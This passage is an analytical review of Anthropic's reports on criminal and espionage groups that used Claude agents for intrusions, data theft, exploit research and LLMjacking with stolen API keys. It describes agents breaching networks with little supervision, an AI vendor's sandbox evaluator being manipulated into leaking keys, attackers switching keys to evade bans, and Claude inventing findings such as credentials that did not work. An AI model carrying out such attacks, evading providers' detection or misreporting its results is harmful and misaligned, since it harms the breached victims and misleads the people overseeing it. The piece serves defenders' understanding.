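The Russian group worked hard to keep its malware hidden. Attackers who sign in with stolen credentials can skip most of that work, as many of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates behind GTG-50014 did. ShinyHunters has been active since at least 2019 and gathers legitimate credentials and personal information to sell or use for extortion, according to its entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue (*ShinyHunters*, 2026).

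Anthropic regards the affiliates' separate clusters of activity as "part of the same overall operation". Matching methods and aims are fairly weak evidence of that, since criminals who had never met could easily settle on the same profitable business. The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) makes the group look more unified than it was by giving the GTG-50014 label to a single French-speaking operator, when Anthropic also applied it to other people.

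### How the business works

The clusters followed much the same cycle. They collected credentials in bulk and kept the ones that worked. They used a credential to enter a company's systems, widened their access and usually went straight to the databases to look for customer data. They copied the data out and stored it, and created new credentials so that they could return after the company cancelled the stolen one. Then they sold the data, demanded money not to publish it, or kept it for later.

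Companies that provide software over the internet were especially valuable victims because they hold data for many other organisations. An intruder who gets into one can often reach its customers too, then threaten to leak their data as well as the provider's. The provider may then feel more pressure to pay.

Some affiliates had other sources of income. The French-speaking operator ran a shop for stolen payment-card records at a web address that imitated the French national police, apparently as branding. The operator also built a searchable collection of data from earlier French breaches, including about 400,000 telecoms customer records with bank details. Affiliates also stole AI keys from several victims and used at least one to run further attacks at the victim's expense.

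The extortion can be much cruder than the theft. The FBI's *ShinyHunters* (2026), a public notice from May, describes threatening texts and calls to victims and their families. It also mentions swatting, making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home.

The FBI issued the notice after an attack on an online learning platform. Bitdefender, a security company, identifies the platform as Canvas, made by the American company Instructure. Instructure said on 12 May that it had reached "an agreement" with the attackers, who supplied what they called proof that they had destroyed the data. Bitdefender infers that Instructure paid. Neither Bitdefender nor the FBI connects the attack to GTG-50014.

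Paying may not end the extortion, because the victim cannot check that every copy of the data is gone. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Connor Moucka pleaded guilty over a similar scheme that brought in more than $2.5 million in ransoms. According to the US Justice Department, Moucka went back to at least one victim and threatened to disclose more of the stolen data.

### Where AI saved labour

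Credentials collected in bulk have to be sorted, since many are out of date or open nothing of interest, and someone must decide which of the rest to use and which to sell. The French-speaking operator had an automated system that sent usable credentials to a chat group as they came in, grouped into more than 100 types of source. This system and a second one supplied the credentials for most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic associates with that operator.

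Some of this automation didn't use AI. The French-speaking operator's system used an existing scanning program for part of the work, and an ordinary script can sort a list without AI. AI probably made such a system quicker to build and maintain, but criminals could have run something like it before language models existed.

The case that AI helps attackers is stronger once they are inside a system. Companies arrange their systems differently, so a criminal with a working credential may not know what it opens or where the valuable data is. Anthropic describes operators who gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets. The AI then examined the system, wrote and ran scripts, summarised what it found and continued until the task was complete. Anthropic compares this to "vibe hacking" and says that very often the operator may not have understood the victim's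 systems at all.

In one breach of a software provider, Claude helped the attacker understand how the provider's systems exchanged data and authenticated users, and helped build tools to export many customers' data at once. A programmer could have done the same by reading the documentation and experimenting, but would have had to start again at the next company. A model can do much of that reading each time, which is very useful to someone who attacks whichever company a stolen credential opens.

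Anthropic says that "security through obscurity", or relying on attackers not to understand an unusual system, is no longer viable. The cases support a weaker conclusion, that obscurity now delays attackers less than it did. They are successful intrusions chosen for being notable, and Anthropic doesn't say how often an agent misread an unfamiliar system or gave up.

Bulk copying was already routine for this kind of crime. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns of UNC6040 and UNC6395* (2025) describes a September 2025 FBI warning, issued three months before the period Anthropic covers, about a group that exported large volumes of data as soon as it had access. Victims sometimes received extortion demands months later from people who claimed to be ShinyHunters. Attackers therefore did not need AI to steal data in bulk, but it probably saved them the work of writing a new export tool for each new system.

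### Speeds and sizes

Anthropic's figures come from several intrusions and measure different things:

| Victim | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| A technology provider | Stole over a terabyte of data, with national identifiers in the hundreds of thousands and payment-card records in the millions |
| An airline | Reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records |
| A software provider | Extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations |
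| More than 40 corporate tenants (organisations' separate areas of a cloud service) | Copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens in about 34 hours |
| Another software provider | Stole data from thousands of its customer organisations |
| A maker of business software | Went from first access to bulk data theft within hours |
| An organisation with a cloud environment | Went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control in about three hours |

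Anthropic names none of the victims. Some rows may describe the same company, so the table does not give a number of victims.

The three-hour figure covers the time the attacker, who already had the token, took to gain control of the environment. It excludes the time spent finding the token and the time spent copying data afterwards. Elsewhere Anthropic writes of "breaches completed in two to three hours", a phrase that Riley (2026) repeats in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*. The three-hour takeover does not quite fit that description because the attacker had not yet stolen the data.

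How impressive three hours is also depends on what the token allowed at the start. Some developers can change almost anything in their company's cloud environment, while others can reach only one small project, and getting from there to full control is much harder. A skilled intruder working without AI might also have gained full control in an afternoon, and Anthropic has no comparison with such an attacker.

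The 34-hour figure is for an affiliate who specialised in reaching companies through their suppliers. Anthropic writes that this affiliate took data from the roughly 200 customers and "then" copied the tokens. CyberScoop reads this as one breach that ended with the token theft. That is the natural reading, but Anthropic does not explain how the 40 tenants relate to the 200 customers, and the two groups may overlap.

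Anthropic adds that AI agents did "nearly all of the work", which could refer to copying the tokens or to the whole breach. A computer can copy 2,100 small records in far less than 34 hours, so the time probably includes the work of reaching them. If so, the agents' share of the work matters more than the speed, because an operator who leaves agents to work for a day and a half can spend that time on another victim.

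The tokens work out to about 50 sets per tenant. Each set could let an attacker act as a user who had already signed in, unless the tokens had expired or the company had cancelled them. Anthropic does not say how many still worked or how many the affiliate used.

### Why malware detection would have missed much of this

An intruder who signs in as a developer can use the cloud service's own functions to look around and export data. The victim's computers may never receive a malicious file, which would leave a scanner with no hash to compare and no suspicious code to match. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* notes that intruders with legitimate access may avoid malware to make themselves harder to detect.

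GTG-20006's agents rebuilt malware to evade security software. Many of the GTG-50014 intrusions hardly encountered that defence, so the attackers had little reason to copy the Russian group's method. A company whose security software recognised every new build of every implant could still have lost its customer database to someone with a working credential. AI can therefore cover much of an intrusion even if adaptive malware turns out to be rare or ineffective.

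Valid credentials may also let an intruder skip several stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain, which leaves the defender with fewer places to interrupt the attack. MITRE lists the use of valid accounts under several tactics, including getting in, staying in and gaining greater privileges, and one credential can serve all of these purposes.

The criminals' cycle is longer than the kill chain. It starts with collecting and sorting credentials, often before they have picked a victim, and continues through storage, sale and extortion after they have stolen the data. Saving labour at these stages makes the criminals more productive, but the victim has almost no chance of observing it.

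Some of the intrusions left more to detect. The attacker who took data from thousands of organisations got in through a flaw in the software provider's web application. Anthropic also lists network backdoors among the ways the clusters kept access, and a security product might recognise one of those. The French-speaking operator was also careless, exposing one of their own servers and several of the credentials that protected their tools.

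### What the attackers claimed and what others confirmed

According to Anthropic, the attackers who broke into an energy company claimed that they could remotely control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Such control could have endangered people and equipment. Anthropic does not report confirming the claim, which an extortionist would have reason to make even if it were false.

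One attacker also claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. The attacker is the only stated source for this, but the claim is believable because the sums are small and a company might well pay an outside researcher without realising who it was dealing with.

Anthropic presents most of the thefts as established, presumably because its investigators could see the work done on Claude. But the airline entry mentions only access to systems that held tens of millions of records, which does not show that anyone stole that many.

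Another ShinyHunters case shows why the distinction matters. *Who is ShinyHunters* (Folgner, 2026) describes how the breach researcher Troy Hunt examined data stolen from the clothing company Carhartt. A first pass found 24.9 million email addresses, but only 12.9 million remained after Hunt removed duplicates and test data.

ShinyHunters also claimed about 284 million patient-related records from McKesson, an American drug distributor. According to Folgner, McKesson confirmed a theft and said the data belonged to a subset of customers in two business units. Fadilpašić (2026), in *NAIC confirms data breach with ShinyHunters claiming 3.1TB of data stolen*, reports that NAIC, the American insurance regulators' association, also confirmed a breach, but the figure of 3.1 terabytes came from the attackers. The NAIC attack used a zero-day in Oracle software, so attacks under the ShinyHunters name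 do not always rely on stolen credentials.

The group's statements became still harder to rely on in September. *ShinyHunters Claims FBI Breach, Says It Stole Data on Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers the group's claim to have taken data on FBI employees and job applicants. The bureau said only that it was investigating activity affecting its recruitment website. *ShinyHunters Defiant After FBI Calls on Members to Come Forward* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by the end of the month, the group was calling the hack a marketing campaign and saying it had never meant to publish the data. Police had by then arrested a suspected leader, which gave the group a reason to play the episode down.

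### Arrests and imposters since September

Dutch police made that arrest in Amsterdam on 15 September, five days after Anthropic published its report. They suspect the 24-year-old man of having a role in the group but do not call him its leader (Politie, *Verdachte aangehouden in onderzoek naar hackersgroep ShinyHunters*, 2026). A court ordered him held for 90 days (ABC News, *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention*, 2026). The FBI's cyber chief then urged other members to make contact "while the choice is still yours" (DiMolfetta, *FBI warns ShinyHunters members to come forward after alleged leader’s arrest*, 2026). The Dutch police do not link the suspect to the accounts that Anthropic banned.

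The arrests gave imposters an opportunity to use the group's name. ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026) summarises an analysis published on 3 December by Cyble, a threat intelligence company. Cyble believes that the real ShinyHunters opened a new leak site on 23 November, and that two other sets of accounts were using the group's name to advertise old breaches as new ones. It relies partly on cryptographic keys that the group had used to sign earlier messages. These keys are firmer evidence of identity than similar methods and aims, which Anthropic used to connect its clusters.

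Cyble also counted 161 entries on the group's previous leak site between October 2025 and mid-October 2026. Of the 157 victims named there, 114 were in the United States. Most of that period overlaps with the one Anthropic covers, so the list may include some of the GTG-50014 victims. But without the names of the GTG-50014 victims, outsiders cannot match Anthropic's figures to a particular breach or compare them with what the victim later found.

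## Three other operations: exploit research, a hacktivist and an attack on AI vendors

Most of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates broke in with leaked or lost credentials. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, put much of its effort into finding unreported software flaws. It had AI agents search for flaws and write exploits around the clock, which Anthropic calls an "exploit foundry". Anthropic argues that attackers used to be short of both working exploits and skilled people to use them, and it found several groups using AI to ease the shortage of exploits.

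### GTG-10007: students, espionage and exploit research

Anthropic believes the group's members probably live in Changsha, in the Chinese province of Hunan. Two were computing undergraduates at a university in the province. One of them had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another, QiAnXin. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that either company knew about the operation. CyberScoop writes that the two undergraduates ran the exploit foundry, but Anthropic says only that they were among several operators.

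Anthropic describes the work as espionage but doesn't name a government behind it. The group studied foreign government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, and collected material that matched the priorities of state intelligence, which suggests a state customer. But it also targeted more than a dozen Chinese companies, and Anthropic says its members concentrated their hands-on hacking "exclusively" on victims in China. Students gaining experience, or freelancers hoping to sell to the state, might have behaved similarly.

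The group ran several workstreams in parallel:

- breaking into organisations
- studying foreign governments' networks
- searching security products for new flaws
- developing and testing malware
- collecting intelligence from public sources

The workstreams shared tools and kept a saved memory of target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each intrusion and standing instructions. A model normally starts each session without information from the last one, so someone has to explain the task again. The saved memory let an agent resume a campaign where the last session had stopped. For some jobs, a lead agent split the work among many others running in parallel.

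Thirteen agents ran on a schedule while the operation's owners were away, downloading public material that included pages from American military and government websites. Another process summarised the material and scored it in the style of an intelligence report. Reading public web pages is not an intrusion, and an ordinary program could have done much of the downloading. AI probably helped more with the summaries, which would otherwise have taken an analyst's time.

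The group targeted roughly fifty organisations in education, retail, energy, health care, finance and other fields, including several government agencies. Anthropic describes three successes. The group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company. It entered a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them. It also stole citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. That last theft is hard to reconcile with hands-on hacking only in China, unless agents carried out nearly all of the theft.

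Anthropic does not say how many of the other organisations the group entered. It also does not report finding the group's malware on a victim's device, so the malware may never have got beyond testing.

### How a suspected flaw becomes an intrusion

One of the group's workflows searched for flaws in network appliances, devices such as firewalls that often stand between an organisation's network and the internet. Within a month, according to Anthropic, it had produced "more than a dozen possible zero day findings". A new flaw in a popular appliance could expose thousands of organisations. But a possible finding is a long way from a break-in:

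| What the attacker has | What it establishes | What Anthropic reports for GTG-10007 |
|---|---|---|
| A possible finding | An agent has some reason to suspect a flaw | More than a dozen in a month, from one workflow |
| A flaw validated in a laboratory | The flaw is real, at least on the attacker's own copy of the product | Several previously unknown flaws in a major security product |
| A successful intrusion | The attacker has entered somebody else's system | Three organisations, none of them clearly through a new flaw |

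A possible finding may be a mistake. The suspicious code may be unreachable from outside, or another part of the product may make the flaw harmless. The vendor may also already know about the flaw, in which case it is not a zero-day.

Laboratory testing removes many of these doubts, but attackers test on a copy whose version and settings they choose, and they can crash it as often as they like without a security team noticing. A real victim may run a different version, restrict access to the device or notice the first failed attempt.

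Besides the flaws in the security product, the group had working exploits for several families of network and security appliances. It tried to exploit the same kinds of appliances at government organisations in several countries. Anthropic calls these "attempts" and does not say that any succeeded. It also doesn't say whether all the exploits used new flaws. Some may have used known flaws, which remain exploitable on devices that nobody has updated.

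When group members worked inside a network themselves, they had often gained access through weak or stolen credentials or exposed management pages. The group's automated exploitation also produced some intrusions, but Anthropic does not link any of them to a zero-day. The exploit research was a serious threat, but its effect on real victims is therefore unknown.

Riley writes that the group ran its exploit foundries "against about 50 organizations", which makes the research sound more successful than it does in Anthropic's account. The 50 include every organization the group targeted, by any method. The several zero-days Martin mentions in the security product are the validated flaws. They are separate from the dozen possible findings, which concern other products and are much less certain.

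Anthropic does not say how many of the dozen proved real in testing. If only a quarter did, the group would still have found about three new flaws in a month, which would be a lot for a small team that included two students.

GTG-10007 looked for flaws mainly in a security product, whereas the Russian group changed its malware until such products stopped recognising it. Security software has extensive access to the computers it protects, so a flaw in it can be very useful to an intruder. Anthropic does not name the product or its maker, or say whether the maker has fixed the flaws.

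### GTG-50029: one hacktivist and 42 targets

In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, along with companies that supplied their software. A hacktivist hacks for a political cause, but Martin points out that Anthropic does not describe this person's motives. Anthropic mentions a "targeted political movement" without naming it.

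The hacktivist used AI across most of the operation. Agents gathered information before and after each break-in, reviewed code, and checked findings from different AI models. Claude also helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in widely used website software. The hacktivist tested the exploit in a laboratory, then used it successfully against at least four victims' websites.

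Unlike in the GTG-10007 case, Anthropic clearly links a new flaw to successful intrusions here. The general method was still familiar, since attackers have exploited website software for decades. Anthropic's statement that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique can therefore be true even though some of the flaws were new.

The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list, a high rate for one person. However, some of the break-ins may have made others easier, because the targets included companies that supplied software to political organisations.

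Anthropic estimates that the hacktivist took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of database copies and other files. They included:

- records of political parties' donors and members
- a mailbox of 15,000 messages
- students' applications, some from children
- data from a payment provider

In one intrusion, agents extracted about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. In another, the hacktivist used a media outlet's website to collect technical details about the browsers of thousands of visitors while looking for the editorial staff's credentials.

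The hacktivist also built a search engine for doxxing, or exposing people's private information. It combined the newly stolen data with tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and justice system records from earlier breaches. Anyone who reached the site on the dark web could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement. The row count is a poor measure of how much the hacktivist personally stole. However, a searchable collection can do more harm than the same files scattered across old leaks.

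Removing an intruder from a victim's network does not undo the exposure of donors' home addresses. In at least one case, cleaning up the network was also difficult because the hacktivist had tampered with the victim's backups, so restoring the website from them would have brought the infection back.

Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI makes low-level hacktivists much more dangerous. The results are impressive for one person, but Anthropic does not say what this person could do before using AI. The hacktivist wrote purpose-built tools and may already have been a good programmer. If so, AI mostly saved time, whereas someone with little experience would have gained much more from it.

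The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use an AI service. The hacktivist searched for keys that their owners had accidentally made public and spread the work across several keys. The owners paid for the hacktivist's use of Claude, which was mixed in with their own.

### GTG-50020: from hotel bookings to AI companies

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, first targeted hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one intrusion it stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, through either a ransom or a sale. Anthropic does not report that anyone paid. The actor also ran fraud schemes that used fake accounts and captured other people's identity checks.

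The actor later turned to the AI industry. Its first known success was against an AI vendor whose automated system evaluated software in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs safely. The actor manipulated the system into exposing the credentials it held, including the vendor's working API keys for several model providers. It then used those keys to continue attacking the vendor while also attacking unrelated targets.

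The sandbox was supposed to contain untrusted software, but the credentials inside it also worked outside, so an attacker who could influence the system did not need to break out to do damage.

In a follow-on campaign, the actor attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating an approach that had already worked with small changes for each target. AI agents suit this kind of campaign because much of the work is adapting one method to many slightly different systems. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the companies lost anything.

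The actor said it wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and it tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. Anthropic states that the stolen keys came from its customers' systems and that the actor never compromised Anthropic's own.

Another group reportedly did gain access to a restricted Claude model in April, through a third-party vendor's environment. Anthropic had announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and withheld it from general release because of its offensive cyber capabilities, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

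Nothing connects that group to GTG-50020. But the episode makes GTG-50020's interest in vendors look sensible, because even a company that guards its own systems well may depend on contractors, testers and suppliers who have access to its models.

### Why attackers want other people's AI keys

Anthropic writes that a stolen AI credential gives an attacker "loot" (something to sell), "compute" (computing power) and "cover" (a degree of anonymity).

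The computing power matters because AI agents can be expensive to run. An agent that works for hours may call a model thousands of times, and running many agents against many targets multiplies the bill. Some ShinyHunters affiliates avoided this cost by moving their attacks onto a victim's key, in one case for about three weeks.

Sysdig, a security company, coined the term "LLMjacking" for the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models, and researchers published the first documented attacks in mid-2024. The Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident response business, describe more recent cases in Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes their finding that in some incidents fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in one day. The total reached $1 million at some organisations before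 anyone cut off the access.

These bills can grow before an accounts department has any reason to check them. In one of Mandiant's cases, attackers made more than 500,000 calls to a model in under eight hours, or over 17 calls a second. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that in several incidents the victim had not activated the AI service and the attackers switched it on themselves. A company can therefore face this risk without using AI.

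An AI provider identifies users by their keys, so a request made with a customer's key looks like it came from that customer, and the provider's records may initially point to an innocent company. This hides the attacker mainly from the AI provider. The target of an intrusion still sees traffic from the servers the attacker uses.

Reselling a stolen key is the simplest way to profit from it, because the thief doesn't have to carry out any further attacks. Anthropic says access to AI has become the only goal of several criminal groups.

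### Resellers of AI access

Thieves often sell keys and sign-in tokens to brokers, who supply fraudulent resellers. The resellers offer cheap access to AI models and replace each stolen credential when its allowance runs out. Their customers include people who want a discount, criminals, and users in countries the provider does not serve.

The discounts are large because victims pay for the usage. One service in Mandiant's investigation charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited access to advanced models while shifting almost $1 million in costs to a single victim, Sugue reports. At that price, the service would have needed about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover those costs itself.

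Anthropic says that customers most commonly expose their keys by accident in public code, websites, mobile apps and chatbots, where thieves constantly look for them. In other cases, malware steals the keys from a person's computer.

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

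Anthropic describes another fake AI service whose malware stayed on victims' devices and watched for new credentials. If a victim noticed the theft and reset the account, the malware stole the new credentials too, so changing them is not enough while the device is still infected.

Evidence from outside Anthropic also points to an organised trade. Techzine describes research by Pillar Security, which set up decoy systems to attract attackers between December 2025 and January 2026. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. The researchers traced three connected actors, whose activities ranged from scanning for exposed AI systems to selling access. A session can be a single automated probe, so the total is not a count of thefts, but scanning on that scale suggests that attackers expected to use or sell what they found.

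By autumn, criminals were also selling attack tools that run on stolen AI keys. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers research by the security company Bitsight, which followed 16 criminal forums from February to August. One seller offered an automated hacking tool that worked with stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, and claimed 1,072 findings across 199 systems. Bitsight could not verify the number, and the seller had an incentive to inflate it. The number also counts findings, not break-ins.

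### Why banning accounts works less well against stolen keys

Anthropic normally responds to misuse by banning the accounts involved. This works best when an attacker has one account and would struggle to get another. An attacker with stolen keys uses other people's accounts and can switch to another key when a provider cancels one.

A ban may also punish the wrong person. If a criminal uses a hospital's leaked key, closing the hospital's account stops the criminal but also shuts down whatever the hospital built on the model. Cancelling only the leaked key is fairer, although it still interrupts the hospital's service until staff install a new one.

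Identity checks have a similar weakness. Anthropic can require a user to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale of Claude. That should make fake accounts harder to keep, but the owner of a stolen key is a real customer who can pass the check. The attacker may then keep using the key unless the check leads the owner to discover the theft.

Even fake accounts can be easy to replace. In one of the distillation cases, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Most hackers lack Alibaba's resources, but they can buy access from resellers who have already collected accounts or keys.

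A ban may also leave an attacker's preparation intact. GTG-10007 saved its target lists, credentials and instructions between sessions. If it kept them on its own computers, as seems likely, it could give them to a model through a new account and continue with little delay.

The hacktivist used stolen keys for a month, but Anthropic gives too little detail to show how quickly providers can respond. It does not say how many keys the hacktivist used, when it first noticed the activity, or whether it cancelled any keys during the month. The campaign might have continued because nobody noticed, which would call for better detection, or because the hacktivist found new keys faster than Anthropic cancelled them, which would call for fewer exposed keys.

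Attackers who use stolen keys can still be detected. Anthropic identified both GTG-50029 and GTG-50020 while they were using other people's keys, because it could examine what the keys were used for as well as whose accounts they belonged to. If a key normally runs a shop's customer-service chatbot, using it to write exploits looks suspicious. This is similar to behavioural detection of malware and has a similar weakness, because writing exploits may be normal if the key's owner is a security company.

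Customers can make a stolen key less valuable. Sugue reports that the Google researchers recommend spending caps and limits on which models a key can use. A cap would have prevented the largest bills in Mandiant's cases. It would be less effective against someone who spreads a modest amount of work over many keys, as the hacktivist did.

Attackers can also avoid commercial providers by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. No provider can then ban an account or see what the attacker is doing. Pogorelec reports that mentions of such models rose sharply on the forums Bitsight followed, and that some members removed the models' safety behaviour themselves. However, Bitsight counted posts, and criminals may talk about a model long before they rely on it in an attack.

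## Which stages AI covered and what people still decided

The table below compares the five cases described so far, which are the basis of Anthropic's argument about the kill chain. Its stages combine Lockheed Martin's kill chain with ATT&CK's tactics, because intrusions with stolen credentials fit the original seven stages poorly. "Stated" means Anthropic says the group used AI for this kind of work. "Implied" means Anthropic describes the work and suggests elsewhere that AI helped. "Not mentioned" means Anthropic doesn't connect AI with the stage, which doesn't rule out AI use.

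| Stage | GTG-20006 (Russian espionage) | GTG-50014 (suspected ShinyHunters affiliates) | GTG-10007 (Chinese-speaking group) | GTG-50029 (hacktivist) | GTG-50020 (attacks on AI vendors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Preparing tools | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Implied |
| Getting in | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
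| Working inside the victim's systems | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Not mentioned |
| Keeping access | Stated | Implied | Not mentioned | Implied | Not mentioned |
| Collecting and stealing data | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Making use of stolen data | Implied | Stated | Not mentioned | Stated | Not mentioned |
| What people decided | Each target, changes to the phishing instructions, direction inside networks | General goals, such as what data to take | Standing instructions; members also took part in intrusions | Tasks for the agents; little else described | Which targets each run covered |

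Evidence of AI use is thinnest for keeping access, where the report states it only for the Russian group. This may be because spies often want to read a ministry's mail for months, while a criminal who can copy a database in a day has less need to stay. Anthropic may also have written less about this stage.

Even where a column is marked "stated" for every stage, AI may not have handled every stage of any one intrusion. GTG-50014 covers several people who worked separately, so one may have used AI to export data while another used it for something else. The group is marked "stated" for making use of stolen data because the French-speaking operator used AI to develop an online shop for stolen card records. Anthropic does not say whether AI wrote the affiliates' ransom demands.

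Anthropic comes closest to giving a continuous account when it describes GTG-10007. Once the group was inside a network, its AI assistant mapped the machines, gained higher privileges, collected credentials, copied data out and moved on to the next machine. Anthropic doesn't say how many networks this happened in, or how often a group member had to step in.

### How much AI did without a person

Anthropic describes a range of autonomy. At the low end, attackers consulted Claude as an engineering assistant while they built malware, phishing kits or surveillance tools. In the middle, Claude ran commands on victims' networks and stole credentials and data, but a person chose each target, as in the GTG-20006 case. At the high end, teams of agents carried out reconnaissance, exploitation and theft against several victims at once, for hours or days, with very little supervision. Anthropic places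 GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 in this last group.

The range describes individual pieces of work better than whole groups. GTG-20006 is in the middle of the range, but some of its scheduled jobs ran with nobody involved. GTG-50020 had one workflow in which a person directed the agents and another in which agents attacked live websites unsupervised.

Anthropic says people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what the agents found, even in high-end operations. But attackers can delegate parts of this work too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortion case in which Claude analysed victims' stolen financial data to work out how much to demand.

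Anthropic also warns that "autonomy and harm are separate axes". Several of the most serious compromises in the September report came from operations that a person directed at every step, but GTG-10007's thirteen collection agents ran unsupervised and downloaded publicly available pages.

Autonomy mostly changes what an attack costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of break-in earns a criminal $1,000 on average but takes $1,500 worth of a skilled person's time, so it isn't worth attempting. If agents cut the cost to $200, the criminal makes an average profit of $800. Anthropic expects lower costs to make less valuable targets worth attacking. Total harm could therefore grow a great deal even if the average intrusion became no worse.

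### What widened after 2025

Attackers had used AI across many stages before September 2026. The August 2025 report describes a Chinese attacker who used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics that ATT&CK then had, during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure. The attacker used Claude mainly for advice and programming.

The extortionist in the same report, GTG-2002, had Claude work inside victims' networks and may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. When early attempts to hide the malware failed, Claude supplied other ways to disguise it. This looks like an early version of GTG-20006's rebuilding, but Anthropic doesn't mention agents in GTG-2002's case that watched for detections and responded without being asked.

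Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, covers GTG-1002, which the company calls a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and had to approve three main steps: moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen credentials to go further into a network, and deciding what data to take.

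The estimate draws on the pace and volume of requests, but Anthropic doesn't define a unit of tactical work. Instead, it gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. The person's share of the time was at most about a seventh in either example, which roughly fits the estimate. But time is a poor measure of importance, since the exploitation could not go ahead until a person approved it.

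The September report calls this group GTG-10002 and describes it as previously reported, so it is almost certainly GTG-1002. Group numbers have four digits in the 2025 reports and five in the September cyber cases, which suggests that Anthropic changed its numbering.

The clearest change by September 2026 was in who used AI this way. Anthropic writes that GTG-1002's way of operating has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. GTG-1002 developed its own agent framework, whereas GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 used publicly available ones. These cases are good evidence that the approach became easier to adopt, but much weaker evidence of how many attackers adopted it, because Anthropic chose striking cases for each report.

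During GTG-1002's operation in 2025, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have credentials that did not work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The problem may have persisted in the 2026 cases. GTG-10007 instructed its agents to provide evidence, GTG-50020 had findings tested again, and GTG-50029 checked findings from different models, which suggests that these attackers did not trust an agent's first answer. Anthropic does not say how often the newer models made such mistakes.

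### What 832 banned accounts show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study of 832 banned accounts published in June, is a better guide to ordinary misuse than the five cases. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) summarised what each account had done between March 2025 and March 2026, matched the activity to ATT&CK and gave each account a risk score.

They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they don't say how many they left out. The 832 are therefore not a random sample of banned accounts, let alone of attackers. But accounts did not have to be especially notable to be included, whereas in the September report they did.

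| Finding | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI to write malware | 560 of 832 (67.3%) | Accounts |
| Used AI to develop attack tools of any kind | 574 of 832 (69%) | Accounts |
| Used AI to disguise files or code | 64.7% | Accounts |
| Used AI for lateral movement | 54 of 832 (6.5%) | Accounts |
| Medium risk or higher | 33.5%, rising to 56.1% | Share of accounts in the first and second half-year |
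| Finding user accounts inside a network | Up 8.9% | Change in occurrences between the half-years |
| Phishing | Down 8.6% | Change in occurrences between the half-years |

The 67.3% refers to writing malware, and the 69% to developing tools more generally. Nearly two-thirds of the accounts used AI to disguise files or code, partly to avoid signatures, so GTG-20006, the group in the Russian case, was doing something common when it used AI to hide malware. It was unusual in having agents watch for detections and respond to them.

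Guru and colleagues also report 13,873 observations, which they sometimes call actions. That is about 17 per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques. An observation is therefore probably one technique used by one account, however many times the account used it, so the total can't be read as a number of attacks.

AI handled lateral movement unusually often in the September cases. Anthropic states that AI moved from machine to machine in two of the five cases, those of GTG-20006 and GTG-10007, while only about one in fifteen accounts in the study used AI for this. Selection probably explains most of the gap. Newer models could also explain some of it, since the study ends in March 2026, as could groups that spread their work over several accounts.

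#### The shift towards work inside networks

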